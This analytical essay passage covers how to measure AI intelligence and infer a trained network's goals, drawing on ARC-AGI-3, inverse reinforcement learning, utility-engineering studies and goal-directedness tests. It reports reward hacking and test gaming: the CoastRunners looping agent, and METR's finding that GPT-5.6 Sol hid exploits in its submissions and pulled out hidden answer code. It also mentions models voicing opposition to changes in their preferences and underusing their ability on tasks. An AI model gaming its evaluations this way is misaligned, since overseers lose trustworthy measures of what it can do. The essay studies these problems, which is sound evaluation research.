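Chollet's formula suggests why memory matters so much. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may, like the forgetful learner, have to rediscover a rule it had already found, and the extra actions lower its score. More reasoning effort can't fully make up for this. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and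 GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the scores came from different harnesses.

OpenAI had already complained about Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings, which retain the model's reasoning and condense its history, let Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 38.3 percent with these settings, and OpenAI compared this with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so the comparison doesn't show that Sol was ahead.

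OpenAI argued, it seems correctly, that a test always measures a model together with some technical setup. The people in the foundation's tests could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter makes a model's position more like theirs in this respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The same interface can still handicap some models more than others if their developers trained them to depend on memory that it removes.

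The Decoder reports that Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. This distinction follows from his definition of intelligence, because preserving a model's reasoning lets it keep what it has learned, while a harness with advice about the games adds to its priors.

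An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how much such priors can affect scores. Researchers built harnesses after studying three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game. In another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

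### Objections to the measure

One objection is that intelligence includes more than learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The other doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Two engineers might learn a new board game equally fast, although only one can design a safe bridge. Chollet can reply that designing bridges is a skill, and that his definition deliberately leaves skill out. That reply is consistent, but someone deciding which engineer to hire, or how much harm a machine could do tomorrow, needs to know about skill.

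*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) avoids much of this dispute by using the ARC tests only as diagnostic references for reasoning, not as a definition of it. A low score can then reveal a weakness, even if a high score doesn't establish how intelligent a system is.

Another objection is that these measures ignore how much computing a system does. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at length or run its own programs without losing points. In a further experiment that let Astra run code, it wrote search programs and planners for individual games. Chollet's formula doesn't count computing either, though he mentions computing, time, energy and risk as factors that an evaluator could add. The foundation replies that counting actions allows a direct comparison between people and machines and penalises blind trial and error. This partly answers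 the objection, because a program must use actions to learn how a game works before it can search through the game's possibilities. But the uncounted computing can still be expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The number of actions a player takes is also an imperfect measure of learning, because players use actions to carry out a plan as well as to learn. Two players who discover a rule after the same five moves can get different scores because one then finds a shorter route to the exit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the release, nevertheless treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing.

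The most serious objection concerns when to start counting experience. ARC-AGI-3 starts when the first game begins, so its count excludes everything a model learned in training. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

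In principle, Chollet's formula handles this case, because it counts whatever a model learned in training as part of its priors. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have higher priors and face less generalisation difficulty, and both would lower its score. In practice, nobody can calculate how many bits of a game's solution a trained network already contains. The foundation instead makes its private games unlike the public ones and excludes harnesses built for the test from its official leaderboard. These precautions make it harder to raise scores through practice or test-specific engineering, but they don't measure a model's priors.

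People don't start from nothing either. An adult learning an unfamiliar game brings decades of experience and whatever evolution built into the human brain, and the human baseline doesn't account for either. Chollet proposes comparing systems that share a similar starting point, with basic human knowledge as the standard. That works for two systems with similar histories, but a language model that has read much of the internet and a person who has grown up handling objects start from such different places that the evaluator has to decide which parts of each history to count.

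## Can an observer tell what a trained network prefers?

An evaluator who scores a system by the system's own preferences doesn't have to choose a set of tasks, but does have to find out what those preferences are. This is easy for the sand counter, because its designers chose its goal. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network this way. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs score well. No particular weight describes the network's preferences, so the evaluator usually has to infer them from its behaviour.

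### Every behaviour fits some goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and researchers have long known that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, if a reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, the agent's behaviour is optimal, however senseless it looks. A reward function that always gives 0 also fits, because no other behaviour could earn more.

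An observer can sometimes reduce the ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments. A person who walks to the kitchen might want the kettle or the fridge, and moving the kettle to another room would show which. But this works only if the person pursues their goal sensibly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent acts sensibly.

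They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result:

policy = planner(reward function)

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme ways to divide up any agent:

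- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants to avoid exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The choice between these descriptions of an agent's goal can change a goal-indexed score from the minimum to the maximum. Under Kosoy's method in the eight-state world, an agent described as wanting to do exactly what it does scores 24 bits, because no other policy earns as much. Under either of the other descriptions, every policy earns at least as much as the agent's, so the agent scores 0. The same is true of any deterministic policy in that world, including one chosen at random.

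### One call at poker

Less extreme explanations can also conflict. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The chance of that would be 1 in 990 if his cards were random, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, either of which would end the hand, and she calls.

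Perhaps Alice wants the money and has judged the odds correctly. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has misread his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. She would make the same call in either case, so the call alone doesn't show whether she wanted to win or lose this hand.

An observer could test which explanation was true by teaching Alice the odds. She would keep calling if she wanted money and start folding if she wanted Bob to win. A mistake about an agent's preferences can therefore stay hidden until the agent becomes more capable.

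In practice, friends could also watch Alice play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. But more observation helps only if they rule out strange ways of planning. Suppose a robot always opens the door with an apple behind it and never the one with a pear. It may want apples and be good at getting them, or want pears and reliably choose the worst way to get them. If someone swaps the fruit, both explanations predict that the robot will still open the door with the apple.

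The robot's two explanations are arguably different names for one machine, because choosing the action with the lowest number is the same calculation as reversing the signs and choosing the highest. But Alice's two explanations describe different calculations, since one estimates Bob's hand from the cards and the other from his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann write each of hers as a short program. Anyone who could read Alice's program and knew what its variables stood for would know what she wanted. In a trained network, the corresponding variables are patterns of numbers without names.

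### The message-length answer

Hanson raised a similar objection in 2008, in the comments on *Optimization*. He wrote that without a narrow enough idea of which preferences are possible, we might explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences. He found it interesting that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky had proposed a test in the post itself, based on *minimum message length*. This is a version of Occam's razor in which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained. Under this test, treating a mind as an optimizer is useful only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens.

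For example, recording where an agent ends up in ten runs of the eight-state world takes 30 bits, at 3 bits per run. If the agent always reaches state 1, an observer might use 10 bits to say that it seeks state 1 and never fails, and then need no more bits to record the results. If the agent moves at random, that statement doesn't shorten the record. A shorter record doesn't by itself show that the agent has a goal, because "it always ends in state 1" is just as short and also describes a ball rolling down a slope. Describing the agent by its goal becomes more useful if it starts in different places and finds its way round different obstacles, since one short statement then helps to predict many routes.

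The test also rules out the explanation that an agent wants to do exactly what it does, if stating that goal means listing all of the agent's behaviour. By contrast, Yudkowsky's example, "Deep Blue wants to win", is short and helps an opponent predict the result of a game.

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky relied on two regularities. Most things people call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between observations, and things of the same kind, such as humans, often want similar things. Another reader objected that people already have detailed expectations, based on themselves, about what intelligent beings should prefer. Anyone judging an alien or artificial mind would have to justify those expectations.

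Armstrong and Mindermann found that even the shortest description of an agent's behaviour may not show what the agent wants. If the shortest program for a chess computer's moves is a search for checkmate, the natural interpretation is that the computer wants to win. But someone could treat the entire program as a planner that ignores its reward function, and add a reward function that is always zero. This adds only a few bits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds only a few bits, and describes a computer that wants to lose but is very bad at losing.

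Armstrong and Mindermann's proof follows the same reasoning. In any correct pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The extreme pairs need only the policy and a few short instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. This depends on using a programming language in which those instructions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

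Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a division most people would accept as reasonable takes longer to describe than the extreme ones. They argue that, for a human, the description would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

Yudkowsky's test is still a good way to decide whether to treat something as an optimizer, but it can't determine the goal without an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and think people must share some, because people often agree about what others want. The obvious assumption for an evaluator is that the agent is reasonably competent. But a goal-indexed measure is meant to measure that competence, so if the evaluator assumes competence to infer the goal, the result partly reflects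 the assumption.

Yudkowsky suggested using some of the evidence to infer a mind's preferences, then inferring its power, and testing both against what happens next. This prevents an evaluator from fitting a goal to results already known. The test would expose a goal that fit the first few observations only by chance, but it would not expose a wrong goal paired with a wrong model of how the mind plans if the two errors cancel out.

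### Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

A more modest approach is to ask how well one particular goal explains what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. The calculation has four steps:

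1. Choose a candidate utility function and decide which of the system's outputs count as decisions.
2. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except the goal and how well it does.
3. Select whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

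As a formula, where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2:

MEG = maximum over π′ of the average of [log π′(action taken) − log(1/number of actions)], added up over all decisions

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best policy from step 2 also does so 80 percent of the time, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (1 bit), the maximum for one choice between two actions.

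The measure distinguishes between agents that had the same average score over announced targets in the eight-state world. The table gives their scores in bits for two candidate goals, assuming that when the flexible agent misses, it is equally likely to end up in any of the other seven states.

| Agent | Goal: reach state 1 | Goal: reach the announced state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 3 | 0 |
| Flexible | 0 | 1.28 |
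| Random | 0 | 0 |

The zeros show why an evaluator has to test the right candidate goal. The fixed-goal agent's behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it looks random to an evaluator who tests only whether the agent is pursuing the announced state.

Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal that its decisions can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because minimising a utility function scores as high as maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an evaluator could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. Alexander and Hutter faced the same choice when they considered taking the absolute value of universal intelligence.

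When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The evaluator still has to limit the class, because the set of all possible utility functions includes one that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does, and any deterministic policy would then get the maximum score. For the mouse, a sensible restriction is to consider only utility functions that depend on whether it gets the cheese.

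MEG measures how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, not intelligence. A mouse can get the maximum score just by walking towards visible cheese, which is easy. A goal-indexed measure of intelligence first needs the information MEG provides, and then an assessment of how difficult the achievement was.

### A game player, a base model and an assistant

An observer can look for a trained network's goal in at least three places: the objective that training rewarded, a tendency that training left in the weights, or the aim of a character that the prompt describes. Which of these best predicts the network's behavior depends on how developers trained it.

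**A game player.** A network trained by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, may have only one objective, such as scoring points. It has no prompted character, so that objective is the natural first guess at its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that played the racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the course, it exploited a bug to score highly by crashing around in circles. A spectator who knew only that it was a race might think the agent wanted to finish and was bad at racing, while someone who knew that training rewarded the score would call the same behaviour skilful.

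Even so, the training objective is only a hypothesis about what the network prefers. One network might seek points wherever they are, while another might have learned only to repeat that loop. Both would earn the same reward in training because they would behave the same way there. Moving the points elsewhere in the game would distinguish them. A network that kept circling would have learned a habit that earned reward in training rather than a general preference for points.

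A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, has an objective, but knowing that objective tells us little about which outcomes the model will bring about. During ordinary training, the text is fixed in advance, and the model is scored on how well it predicts the next word, whether the writer wants peace or war. Given the opening of a miser's or a saint's diary, a good predictor continues with that writer's concerns. The 2022 essay *Simulators* is associated with this account, in which the model imitates many characters and the goals belong to them.

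Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning. They describe the models as dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by a rule, and argue that hardly any such systems optimize a fixed objective. This is compatible with the proof that every behaviour is optimal for some reward function, because the proof chooses the reward function afterwards to match the behaviour, while Hägele and colleagues fix the objective before looking at the behaviour.

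If an evaluator prompts a base model to write as the sand counter, the text may express a consistent desire to count sand. The evaluator could score that character by its own preferences. Another prompt would replace the character without changing the network's weights, so the score wouldn't describe the network in general. Switching characters this way also violates Yudkowsky's assumption that preferences stay the same for longer than the interval between observations.

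Further training usually gives a language model a default character, an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. This character appears without a special prompt, so it must come from the weights, but the same weights can produce other characters too. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a chat model simulate American politicians by telling it at the start of each prompt who it was. They then estimated how much each simulated politician valued various outcomes. The values for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

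Changing the weights can also change the default. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 questions to match the votes of simulated citizens with profiles from US census data. On questions it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the citizens' majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The default character's preferences are therefore a property of the weights, but only in the sense that the same weights and prompt tend to produce them again. The network doesn't pursue them under every prompt, whereas the sand counter pursues its goal whatever anyone asks. An evaluator who wants a goal-indexed score for an assistant has to specify both the network and the prompt.

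### Choices between 500 outcomes

Whichever character gives the answers, its preferences can provide a ranking only if they are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested the consistency of preferences in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. They then asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and it had to answer with a single letter. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options so that a bias toward one position would not affect the result.

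There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about a sample that they chose to be informative. They then fitted a utility to each outcome in the form of a bell curve, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 percent of the time. The preferences are more coherent when these utilities better predict choices left out of the fitting.

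The fit improved with model size. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

Mazeika and colleagues found signs that the models' preferences had more structure than a ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They also wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good ending. If the chances are 70 and 20 percent, and a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. It did not hold when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion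 less likely, which suggests that the models' valuations partly reflected ordinary cause and effect.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across prompts in seven languages, with different option labels, with spelling errors, and with long passages of unrelated software code. This is good evidence that the rankings don't come from one peculiar prompt, but weaker evidence that they would hold in other situations, because in every version the model still chose between short descriptions and its choices had no consequences.

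The treatment of inconsistent answers is more debatable. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as an expression of indifference and count it as an even split, which makes the fitted utilities predict other choices considerably better. But a model with a slight preference for the car and a stronger habit of answering "A" would also answer "A" in both orders. Averaging the two orders hides the difference between indifference and bias, although the model still makes a definite choice in any single conversation.

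A model could also rank outcomes consistently without having the ranking as a goal. It might simply report what most people would choose, without trying to bring any outcome about. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities were more similar, and suggested that overlapping training data might explain this. They also trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but a network that only predicts human opinions would contain it too.

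Some of their tests came closer to measuring action by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities therefore predict something beyond the original comparisons, but even these models often chose something else. These answers are also only statements. To find out whether a model pursues an outcome, an observer would have to give it the means to bring that outcome about and see what it did.

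The most striking results come from *exchange rates*. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to how GPT-4o's utility rose with the number of lives saved in each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

From these curves, they concluded that the model would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Such ratios can magnify small differences. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b produces a ratio of 10, and if a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 does. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives has a small a, so it will appear to make extreme trades. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly. An evaluator then has to decide whether the denial is insincere, the comparisons are misleading, or the model has no single preference that both reflect.

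These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mazeika and colleagues used only chat models in most of their experiments. The results can't show how much of the coherence was already in the base models and how much came from training them as assistants.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Fitting utilities to averages reveals what a model tends to choose, but an agent's results also depend on what it does in each individual run. Hägele and colleagues studied how much models vary when they face the same task repeatedly. They divide a model's error into two parts:

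error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its average answer is nearly right but individual answers are often wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40 percent. Its Brier score, one of the error measures they use, is 0.8. Variance accounts for 0.48 of that, so the model's incoherence is 60 percent. If it improves to 90 percent correct, its error falls to 0.2, but its incoherence rises to 90 percent. High incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model fails often.

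Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software problems, and questions such as whether a model would accept being modified. As models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

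Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged repeated one-letter answers before fitting a ranking, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured the variation that averaging removes, often after long reasoning. A model's average choices could form a consistent ranking even if its individual attempts at a long task differed from one another.

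One example from Hägele and colleagues challenges the stability of preferences that researchers elicit by asking models. When they asked Sonnet 4 about disconnection, its response differed in nearly every sample. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, based on single-letter choices, that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. For open-ended questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. They varied more when the model reasoned for longer. Some of this variation may reflect different reasons for the same decision, so it doesn't show how often the decision itself changed.

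Hägele and colleagues avoided having to guess the goal by running a synthetic experiment. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that larger networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. But the networks learned to copy individual steps and never received a reward for reaching the bottom, so the result may apply more to imitation than to a game player that learns from whether it wins.

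Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance as a sign that it pursues no stable goal. Neither inference is reliable when the evaluator has set the target. A model that believes a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias even if its only aim is to answer correctly. The sand counter might guess at random on a multiple-choice test because it doesn't care about the result. With four options, half of its error on the Brier score would be variance, even though its goal never changes.

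Averaging can make a system's answers more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But they point out that a system acting in the world often can't go back and try again. An evaluator could still use averaged choices to estimate a network's ranking, then score each individual run by that ranking. If the runs scored badly, the evaluator would have to determine whether the network was failing to get what it preferred or the estimated ranking was wrong.

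## What do test scores measure when a model has aims of its own?

Most tests of language models don't require knowing what the model prefers. The evaluator writes the questions, decides which answers are correct and averages the results. Researchers call the questions and scoring rule together a *benchmark*. A benchmark score is therefore a goal-averaged measure over a short list of goals that the evaluator chose.

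To earn a point, a model usually has to be able to answer the question and also use that ability to answer it. Suppose that a model pursues the assigned goal on a fraction t of the questions and succeeds on a fraction s of those. On the rest it does something else, and is right by luck a fraction g of the time. Then:

score = t × s + (1 − t) × g

On a test with four options per question, guessing at random gives a score g of about 0.25. A model that always tries and gets 70 percent right scores 0.7. A model that could get everything right, but tries on only 60 percent of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, which is also 0.7. To score higher, the first model needs to learn more, while the second may only need a different instruction.

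Failures can also have more mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer, so it looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions. Grouping averages out accidental failures, but it can't distinguish a model that always ignores one kind of question from a model that can't answer it, because both produce equally stable patterns.

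### A definition made from a weighted average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on an average of this kind. An AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

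| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score about 51. If knowledge, language and mathematics together made up half the total, it would score about 68. Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose weights within each domain. Planning a sequence of actions towards a goal is worth 1 point in 100, the same as recognising letters and words. That weight may suit a profile of human abilities, but someone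 assessing a machine that will run a warehouse would probably want planning to count for more.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. An AI that scored 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, though Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects to adding the domain scores, because exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores would remove this problem, but would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

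Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile because the total can mislead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, draws on the same theory for its generality score but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so an AI with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing and moving would score 0.5.

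None of these weights determines whether a model must act without being asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether success in response to a prompt is enough. An AI that acted only when instructed might therefore score 100, while the sand counter, which needs no instructions, would score close to zero.

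### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also pursue the score instead of the task. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) says this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how consistently the model finishes each task, then estimates the task length at which it would succeed 50 percent of the time.

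METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of software setup.

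The estimate depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator discards the attempts with cheating, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The horizon falls below that task length under the first rule and above it under the other two.

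Choosing between the scoring rules partly means choosing whose goal to score. METR wanted the model to solve each problem without cheating, and its standard method scores the model on that goal by counting cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success instead scores the model on getting past the checks by any means. Whether the CoastRunners agent played well or badly also depends on whose goal is scored.

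However, neither figure is a goal-indexed score. Nobody has shown that Sol prefers to get past the checks, and it is uncertain whether such models have stable preferences at all. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

The 270-hour figure also overstates what the exploit required, because it credits the model with the full length of the task. A task's length is the time a person needs to solve it, but a person who found the answer in a hidden file might finish in minutes. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. It is still the right rule for a client who wants a working program, because an exploit doesn't provide one.

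Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative if the model cheats more on some kinds of task than on others.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It believed Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

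### Ability that a model doesn't use

Cheating shows that a model is doing something other than the assigned task. Low effort is harder to spot because it looks like lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish low effort from lack of skill by testing the parts of a task separately and using the results to predict how well the model should do on the whole task.

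In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. There are three to five blocks to choose from, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by a random amount, typically around a tenth of the block's height. Repeated readings give a better estimate. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
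2. Simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of its towers is the predicted result.
3. Simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random, which gives the random result.
4. Give the model the whole task and record the actual result.

The score is then:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the prediction is 17 and the model's towers average 16. The model scores 0.5 because it has achieved half the improvement that its measuring skill allows. A model that is worse at measuring might have a predicted average of only 16, and it would score 1 if it reached that. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this score separates effort from skill. Their measure would give a low score to a mouse that wanted the cheese but saw too poorly to find it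 reliably.

Everitt and colleagues also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. They tested separately whether a model could think of possible arrangements, work out the heights and choose the best option. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

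Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information, although the margins of error make this uncertain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

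Lower skill did not necessarily mean lower goal-directedness. No model did the building task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. GPT-4o was almost perfect when tested only on building a specified tower, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The order of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure picks up a general tendency.

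Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it remained far from the predicted result.

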